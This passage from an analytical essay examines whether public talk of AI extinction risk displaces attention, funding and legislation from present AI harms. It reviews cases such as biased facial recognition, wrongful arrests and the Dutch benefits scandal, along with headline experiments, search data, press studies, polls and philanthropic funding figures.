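Refusing to build AI would also have had drawbacks. One of Ngo's critics imagined that everyone worried about extinction had stayed away from capabilities work 15 years ago. In that scenario, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have developed AI, but more slowly. No heads of AI companies would now be warning that their products might be dangerous, and people who warned governments about the danger would look like complete outsiders.

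Jan Kulveit works with an AI alignment research group in Prague. By his account, the group discussed in early 2023 why language models needed space to work through problems and how software around them could make them better agents. They thought that publishing these ideas would speed up capabilities, so they wrote nothing and returned to theory. Kulveit said that holding back led to trouble keeping staff and raising money. The group's funding improved in 2026, but he still thinks it is difficult to give people credit for work they chose not to do.

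## The argument that talk of future catastrophe displaces present harms

Critics say that the harms AI systems have already done to people get less attention, money and legislation because so many influential people are talking about extinction. This could be true even if safety research had never sped up AI development.

### Three cases of harm

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent.

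Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test six months after publication. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent and IBM's to 17 per cent. Amazon, which the first study hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31 per cent for the same group. Publicity seems to have made companies fix their products, which helps explain why critics care so much about which harms get attention.

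Police use related software to identify suspects, and its mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. A program had searched 49 million photographs and matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft that someone else committed. In 2023 a false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. Both are Black, as are most of the known victims of such errors.

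The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, by an early official estimate. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International found that the risk score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims weren't told why the model had picked them. Parents who had made a small mistake could be forced to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, since the rules were harsh and officials had been treating whole groups as suspects before the model existed.

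The third case involves a general-purpose model. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, but a fault in how it answers them could seriously harm many people.

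### What the critics object to

In their 2023 DAIR statement answering the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected to the letter's language as well as its priorities. They argued that describing software as a "powerful digital mind" shifts responsibility from the companies that built it to the software. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

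The journal *Nature* took a similar position that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial's two main complaints are that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which benefits technology companies, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

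Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, open *The AI Con* with a meeting on AI at the US Senate in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna think no data supports these numbers, and that they let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring people like Williams and Woodruff. They are equally critical of those who promise an AI utopia. They see the two camps as sharing a fantasy about what the technology can do, according to a review of the book, netwars' *The AI Con* (2025).

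That judgement depends partly on their view of language models. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American before the first reasoning models, they wrote that such systems don't understand text and can't reason. The claim about reasoning has become much harder to defend. But the displacement argument doesn't depend on it, because a legislature could neglect wrongful arrests even if the future danger it focused on were real.

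### Attention

People who make the displacement argument may mean that talk of catastrophe uses up attention or money, that companies would rather discuss catastrophe than present harms, or that such talk has narrowed the meaning of "safe". These claims depend on different premises, and some are much more plausible than others.

Blake Richards and colleagues argue from attention in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023). People and institutions can attend to only so much, and they take cues from one another about what matters, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. But a limited total isn't enough to show that present harms lose out:

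change for present harms = change in total − change for catastrophe − change for everything else

Suppose a newspaper prints 100 technology articles a month, of which 10 are about present harms from AI, 2 are about catastrophe and 88 are about other subjects. If it starts printing 12 about catastrophe, the ten extra articles could replace those on present harms, but they could also replace ten on other subjects or add to the total. The argument works only if the newspaper has a fixed amount of space for the dangers of AI, which the two subjects must share. This is more plausible for a parliamentary committee that has set aside one morning for AI than for a newspaper.

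For the argument to hold, talk of extinction must also be the cause of any fall in coverage of present harms. Coverage may instead fall because an election has started or because readers are tired of the subject.

### Money

Talk of catastrophe takes money from work on AI's present harms only if some funders of research on catastrophe would otherwise have paid for that work. Many donors close to effective altruism probably would not have, since their next choice might have been malaria nets or pandemic prevention. A government department or a company with one budget for responsible AI is more likely to have done so.

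Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a stronger argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other, but think this stops being true when donors rank causes by expected value, the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A small chance of extinction then outweighs any harm to a limited number of people, and rights such as dignity don't enter the calculation.

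The arithmetic partly supports them. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives, far more than the number of families in the Dutch scandal. But a donor needs to know what the next grant would achieve. If a million-euro grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, it saves 0.008 lives on average, and an audit of benefit software could easily be the better choice. If the donor also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same grant saves 10,000 lives on average and does far more good than the audit could.

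Loi and colleagues are therefore right about donors who value distant generations as much as living people and base decisions on tiny probabilities. Few donors allocate all their money this way. Open Philanthropy, whose alignment spending Loi and colleagues criticise, also funds work on malaria and farm animals.

### Companies' interests

The argument about companies assumes that they influence which risks get discussed and have a reason to prefer the distant ones, but not that total attention is fixed. Loi and colleagues argue that a company can discuss extinction without threatening its business, because its profits are safe if a superintelligent system stays under control and no longer matter if the system kills everyone. A rule about stolen training data or biased hiring software, however, would cost the company money now. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender point to the voluntary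 commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 and call them toothless.

Rules about future systems can also cost companies money now, for example by requiring them to delay a model or pay for outside tests. Some company leaders have argued against focusing on distant risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculation about the future shouldn't crowd out current problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained about the focus on doomsday at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. A company that wants to avoid rules on its largest models has good reason to call extinction a distraction. Companies probably emphasise the risks that suit them, which aren't always the distant ones.

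### The meaning of "safe"

In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, calls safety "necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic". He worries about software that works as designed and resists hacking but still treats people unjustly. For example, a program might reject a job applicant for reasons correlated with her race or sex. She would have to prove this, but if the program doesn't explain its decisions, she has no evidence and may not suspect it. The developer could then call the program safe because nobody can see the harm.

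Deepak P. fears that the label "safe AI" will make predictive policing, or software that sets gig workers' pay, seem respectable. He thinks preventing this takes transparency about a system's code and data, the goals its developers gave it, and the reasons for each decision. In its 2023 order on AI, the US government instead asked developers to share safety results with it.

He also finds signs of this change in European law. In the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, while a press release on the December 2023 political deal promised that AI would be "safe". This is weak evidence, because the same sentence also promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy.

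His main point is stronger, and a broader definition of safety doesn't fully answer it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want AI safety to include every effort to reduce harm, note that some work on transparency and accountability still falls outside it. For example, explaining a decision to a rejected applicant may give her justice without improving the next decision. Interpretability research mostly serves engineers and doesn't give her that explanation.

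This argument requires no competition for attention or money. It requires only that officials or customers treat a narrow test of safety as sufficient.

### A philosophical test of the argument

Swoboda and his co-authors, most of them philosophers, set out the premises of the distraction argument. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives who argue for self-regulation dominate policy debates, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

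Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims weakest. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also react to present harms that embarrass them. Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning training data may reduce bias but do little to prevent extinction.

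Some of their reasoning is questionable, including their claim that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk has increased investment. Fear of AI helped persuade Elon Musk to put money into DeepMind and OpenAI, and people with similar fears supplied most of Anthropic's early funding. These investments came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain them.

The paper's examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. A company that apologises for an embarrassing product may still steer legislators towards distant risks. Legislators spent months on the catastrophic risk bill before Newsom vetoed it, so the veto doesn't show that the bill took no time from other subjects. The paper's evidence that attention to present harms held up comes largely from one 2023 blog post. Even if attention didn't fall, it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. One of the paper's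 authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, though this doesn't refute the paper's argument.

The paper also leaves out the argument about the meaning of "safe". It examines the four effects one by one, but its formal version of the displacement argument puts them all in a single premise. A critic needs only one of them to be real and harmful. Swoboda and colleagues fairly criticize popular versions of the argument for asserting causes without demonstrating them, but they haven't shown that displacement didn't happen.

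### Shared remedies

The most common reply to the critics is that people can worry about two things at once. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) give this reply to the Nature editorial. Both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They add that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive software damages people's mental health, for example, society will be less able to deal with any other threat. Loi and colleagues similarly describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies and leave governments unable to cooperate against a catastrophe. They think longtermists neglect this route to catastrophe because it is hard to model.

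Present harms and future catastrophes may also call for some of the same remedies. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) name independent audits, standards and human oversight. Outside auditors with access to a chatbot could test both whether it encourages suicidal users and whether it helps people make a pathogen. If courts made OpenAI pay for deaths like Raine's, every developer would have more reason to look for dangerous faults before release. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some harms even have the same technical source, since language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what is in their training data. They recommend that companies stop separating their ethics and safety teams.

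The overlap is largest for general-purpose models. The Dutch risk model was fairly ordinary software in a tax office, so no rule for the most powerful AI systems would have applied to it. The parents needed an explanation of the decision, a fair hearing and a less punitive law.

Shared remedies can also conflict in their details. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to disclose how they build their models, which would help outsiders find bias, but some safety researchers, including those at MIRI, have kept results private for fear of helping others build dangerous systems. An audit for discrimination needs data about the people affected, while an audit for biological weapons needs biologists and considerable secrecy. A law could require both audits, but someone would still have to divide the budget between them.

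Price and Connelly also argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, which makes their first argument less reassuring. They suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. By that standard, even a very low estimate of extinction risk would require a large effort. This reasoning is sensible if the estimates are meaningful. But it comes close to prioritizing extinction risk in the way Loi and colleagues fear, and people who think the risk is imaginary won't accept it.

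### The reverse complaint

Some people worried about extinction make the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention from future catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller current problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others say that bias and misinformation have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials stop listening before anyone mentions extinction. Some also worry that companies will fix the visible faults one by one, satisfy the public and continue building more dangerous systems.

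Both complaints can be right in different places. An international summit might neglect discrimination to discuss extinction, while a state legislature neglects extinction to discuss deepfakes. But anyone who rejects one complaint because the total amount of attention isn't fixed has to apply the same reasoning to the other.

People who want to halt AI development sometimes say that a halt would have the added advantage of giving society time to deal with bias and unemployment. This is true of harms that new models would bring, but a halt would not have helped Williams, because the police were already using the software.

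### Evidence for and against each version

| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Coverage or hearings on present harms fall when talk of catastrophe surges, while other technology subjects hold steady | Present harms keep or gain attention during such a surge, after allowing for interest in AI generally |
| Money | A funder moves grants from work on present harms to catastrophic risk, or says it chose between them | Money for catastrophic risk comes from donors who would never have funded work on present harms |
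| Companies' interests | Internal documents or lobbying records show a company promoting rules on future systems to avoid rules on its products | Companies oppose both kinds of rule equally, or dismiss catastrophe to avoid regulation |
| Meaning of "safe" | Regulators or customers accept a product as safe without asking whether it discriminates | Safety tests and laws also cover discrimination, explanations and appeals |

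Simple trends are a poor test of whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms, because ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. A better test would use a moment when talk of extinction jumped but the technology hardly changed, such as the days after 30 May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Survey experiments, which show different headlines to randomly chosen people, are even better at separating cause from coincidence, but they can't measure how a newsroom or a parliament divides its time.

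## Evidence from public opinion and the press

Randomised experiments suggest that reading about human extinction doesn't make people worry less about the harms AI is already causing. This finding is about readers' opinions, but the displacement claim is also about what newspapers print, donors fund and legislators pass. Much less is known about the press. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether stories about extinction replace stories about present harms.

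### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone.

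The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a given harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

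| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
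| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck alone.

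People who read about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing existential harm. They didn't think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they thought it was slightly more capable of that too. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They gave the two kinds of harm about the same score for impact, even though existential harm could mean the end of humanity, which suggests that the impact question was a crude measure.

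Only one result points towards displacement. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The effect is plausible because a biased hiring program may well look like a smaller problem to someone who has just read about extinction.

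The third experiment found no such fall. It was larger, and participants rated every harm instead of one chosen at random from each category, so its estimates are probably more reliable. Its P values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its ten-point questions about immediate harm. But all its participants were American, so it couldn't show whether the fall had come from the British half of the earlier sample.

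These experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect stated concern, but weaker evidence of how years of coverage do. By 2024 the participants had already lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so five more headlines may have added little to their concern.

Participants could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas editors, funders and legislators have to choose among harms and may respond differently. The control group read nothing, so the experiment did not test what happens when a newspaper replaces an article about a wrongful arrest with one about extinction.

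Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Searches and followers in 2023

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) uses records from search engines and social media to compare attention before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the one-sentence warning about extinction made existential risk prominent. Unlike surveys, these records show what people chose to look at. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

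Grunewald looked at Google searches for 14 topics, organisations and people connected with present harms. Interest in 11 of them was higher after that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. It rose by 0.5 standard deviations for algorithmic bias, 1.0 for AI ethics and 1.3 for copyright. It fell by 0.5 for lethal autonomous weapons and slightly for Emily Bender and the Alan Turing Institute. On Twitter, prominent critics of current AI systems seemed to gain followers faster during and after the warnings than before, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. Grunewald also looked at grants and new policies, and found little sign that they had shifted away from present harms.

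However, talk of extinction could have displaced interest in present harms even if searches for both rose. Millions of people had just discovered ChatGPT, so interest in most AI subjects would probably have grown anyway. Suppose daily searches for algorithmic bias rose from 100 to 150 while searches for AI extinction rose from 10 to 60. If searches for algorithmic bias would have reached 180 without the talk of extinction, that talk reduced them by 30 a day.

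Grunewald tried to address this problem by estimating the effect of interest in existential risk after allowing for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright was 0.3 lower than his model would otherwise predict, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, was 0.3 higher. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He named copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but his estimate for AI ethics was also slightly negative (−0.1), with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero.

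He called this weak evidence, because something missing from the model could have affected both kinds of search. The result is also doubtful because interest in existential risk apparently increased searches about Bender (0.4) more than searches about Eliezer Yudkowsky (0.1), who is far more closely associated with the subject. Perhaps journalists asked Bender to respond to the warnings about extinction. If so, she gained attention as a critic of those warnings, which may have done little to help people misidentified by facial recognition.

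Some people who reject the displacement claim point out that environmentalists rarely accuse climate activists of distracting from habitat loss or overfishing. Grunewald is unpersuaded because he thinks few environmentalists care only about present damage, so hardly anyone would complain, whereas many critics of AI reject the speculative risks altogether. Climate change could in principle have drawn attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but Santosh Harish, whom Grunewald cites, thinks rich countries took up climate change after getting air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

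### What newspapers print

Existential risk makes up a small part of news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language online news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find articles that described effects of AI and to summarise the harmful effects, and found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. About half of the articles covered risks the researchers classed as societal. Existential risks appeared in 6.7 per cent of articles in North America and 9.0 per cent in Europe.

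Newspapers' politics also affect which dangers they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. Overall, socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage.

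*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) looked more closely at 208 articles from a single year of The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. These newspapers also emphasized AI's current effects more than speculation about the future.

Coverage of extinction, though a small share of the total, could still have displaced coverage of present harms. Extinction could also have dominated the news for a few weeks without much changing an average over almost three years. The 27-country collection leaves out most paywalled articles, so it probably misses some of the newspapers that legislators read.

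Coverage of AI became more alarming in tone after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of 5,846 articles from before and after the release. Wording connected with danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of what it counted, an increase of about a quarter. References to "AI risks" that didn't specify the risk also became more common. Such vague warnings might draw attention from present harms even without mentioning extinction, because readers don't learn from them whom AI has hurt.

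*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasised caution about AI more than innovation or collaboration. A cautionary story can be about deepfakes or the end of the world, so this finding doesn't show which kind of danger is taking up a growing share of coverage.

The closest thing to a count of both kinds of story over time is *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,705 articles mentioning AI from six Spanish newspapers in the year after ChatGPT's release. The study classified 547 statements about risk by who or what was in danger. Civilisation and humanity accounted for 27.7 per cent of them and individuals for 26.5 per cent.

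Between April and May 2023, mentions of risks to civilisation rose from 25 to 31, and mentions of risks to individuals fell from 24 to 17. This is roughly what displacement would look like, but numbers this small often change by as much through chance. The newspapers also published more articles about AI in May (316, up from 234 in April), so both kinds of risk received fewer mentions per article. In November, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, mentions of risks to civilisation peaked at 42, but risks to individuals also received more attention than usual.

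García-Orosa and colleagues link the increase in May to the warning about extinction, but the warning came out on 30 May, so it can't explain much of the increase. Their method also favours abstract dangers because they searched for the word "risk", which almost always appears in articles about extinction but may not appear in a report of a wrongful arrest. Their category of risks to civilisation also includes disinformation campaigns and autonomous weapons.

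The Spanish figures give more support to *Nature*'s complaint that executives dominate the debate. Businesses accounted for 21.5 per cent of the voices, compared with 3.8 per cent for charities and similar groups and 4.6 per cent for ordinary people. García-Orosa and colleagues also suggest that companies may promote existential risk to divert attention from immediate risks. Their evidence is that newspaper commentators made the same accusation, which shows that the suspicion was common but not that it was correct.

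### What the public fears

The largest recent American survey suggests that talk of extinction has not taken over public concern about AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported that 64 per cent feared job losses and 56 per cent feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking. Misinformation came third, at 52 per cent. The fear that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation came last, though 27 per cent of respondents still held it, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

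Rankings like this depend on which worries a pollster lists. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24 per cent chose blackouts, ahead of job losses at 21 per cent.

Fear that AI will take jobs has grown despite years of warnings about extinction. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73 to 79 per cent in one year. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

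These polls are only indirect evidence about whether fear of extinction draws attention from present harms. Losing a job to AI is still mainly a fear about the future, and the critics are mostly worried about other harms, such as discrimination and wrongful decisions by software. Worries about jobs or electricity bills could be reducing public concern about those harms, with fear of extinction having little effect.

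Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then. The 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's spread and the warnings about extinction both came before the 2023 survey, so the series can't separate their effects.

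### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Some campaigners who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. They couldn't give every message a high score, as participants in Zurich's experiments could.

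Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk was the weakest theme overall and the weakest or second-weakest for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Inequality, the theme closest to the critics' concern with discrimination, also did badly. So did mental health, but mainly because of one message about someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. People chose the other two mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. With only three messages per theme, unlucky wording can change a theme's position, and it could also have affected existential risk. The test measured which messages people found persuasive, not whether they went on to sign anything.

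Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If other campaigners follow their advice, worry about extinction will lead to more publicity for present harms rather than less. But these campaigners would have reason to focus on harms that frighten parents and workers rather than ones that mostly affect small or unpopular groups.

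The Seismic Foundation, which was behind part of this research, had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60 per cent) than about its effect on jobs (57 per cent). People ranked AI low when they compared it with war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. For most of the public, extinction and present harms from AI may therefore compete for attention more with these other problems than with each other.

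Google searches also suggest that a vivid present harm can still get attention after years of talk about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose when the one-sentence warning appeared in May 2023 but barely changed around the Bletchley Park summit. In August 2025, when newspapers reported Adam Raine's death, searches for "AI suicide" jumped and searches for "AI regulation" finally rose from almost nothing. Few present harms are as shocking as a teenager's death, so victims of other harms may not get this kind of attention.

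### A direct test of displacement in the press

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small. The studies of newspapers mostly compare countries, outlets or subjects. To test for displacement, researchers would need to check whether coverage of present harms falls in the weeks after a surge of coverage about extinction.

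The warning of 30 May 2023 suits this test better than the other surges of that year. The pause letter came out in the same month as GPT-4, and the month of the Bletchley Park summit was also the month in which OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Researchers would count each newspaper's weekly articles about specific harms, such as wrongful arrests, unfair benefit decisions and sexual deepfakes. They would then compare newspapers that gave the warning a lot of space with newspapers that gave it little:

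effect = (H₂ − H₁ with heavy coverage) − (H₂ − H₁ with light coverage)

H₁ is the average number of articles about present harms per week before the warning, and H₂ is the average after it. Suppose the newspapers with heavy coverage go from 10 such articles a week to 11, and those with light coverage go from 10 to 14. The effect is 1 − 4 = −3, so the surge displaced three articles a week even though coverage of present harms grew in both groups. This comparison deals with the problem of two rising lines in Grunewald's data.

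The calculation assumes that coverage in the two groups of newspapers would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers could check whether their coverage had changed by similar amounts in the months before the warning. They would also need to allow for new cases of harm, since one lawsuit can produce dozens of articles. Court records might help them do this, but databases of AI incidents wouldn't help much, because they rely heavily on news reports.

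Articles that discuss both subjects need a separate count. Many reports of the warning probably quoted critics who said present harms mattered more. Counting these articles as coverage of present harms could hide displacement, and leaving them out could exaggerate it. Researchers should also follow the newspapers for about a year. An investigation of something like the Dutch benefits scandal takes months, so if an editor cancelled one, the next week's coverage wouldn't show it.

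The test would need far more articles than the Spanish study had. A count of 24 mentions a month typically varies by about five by chance, so researchers could not tell a fall of a fifth from chance variation. The 27-country collection averages 480 articles a month that describe harm, and it covers the months around the warning. That might be enough for a first attempt, although researchers would have to add newspapers behind paywalls.

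Researchers would also have to count articles about other technology, since coverage of the warning might have displaced stories about phones and social media rather than stories about AI's present harms.

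## Evidence from grants, staff and research papers

Foundations and companies have to divide limited budgets, unlike people answering a survey. If concern about catastrophe takes resources from work on present harms, the losses should appear in grants, staffing and research. Philanthropic money for work on catastrophic risk has grown far faster than money for work on present harms, but the two come almost entirely from different donors. Technology companies have closed both ethics teams and long-term safety teams. The best evidence of displacement is that AI companies' published papers have moved away from bias and towards alignment, though commercial pressure could also explain that.

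### Money for catastrophic risk

Most of this money comes from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates for the years up to 2022, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the foundation's own totals since 2024.

| Year | Amount | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|
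| 2017 | About $9 million | The whole field |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Donors in effective altruism |
| 2022 | About $73 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (forecast) | Coefficient Giving |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

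The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list of eleven funders, gives rough figures for the others. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* assigns 86 per cent of that to AI. Macroscopic, which had invested in Anthropic under an earlier name, gave about $30 million. Including Coefficient Giving's own figure, the list totals a little over $500 million for 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 total about $1.8 billion.

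These totals are uncertain. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the forecast for Longview doubles its figure for the first six months. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the $168 million that the field's largest funder gave. But by any of these figures, spending has grown greatly since 2017.

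Some of this funding is for problems other than extinction. The 2026 forecast includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and whose interests include cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people.

### Money for present harms

Grants for work on present harms are harder to add up because foundations often make them under headings such as labour, democracy or civil rights. Individual grants are much smaller. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three.

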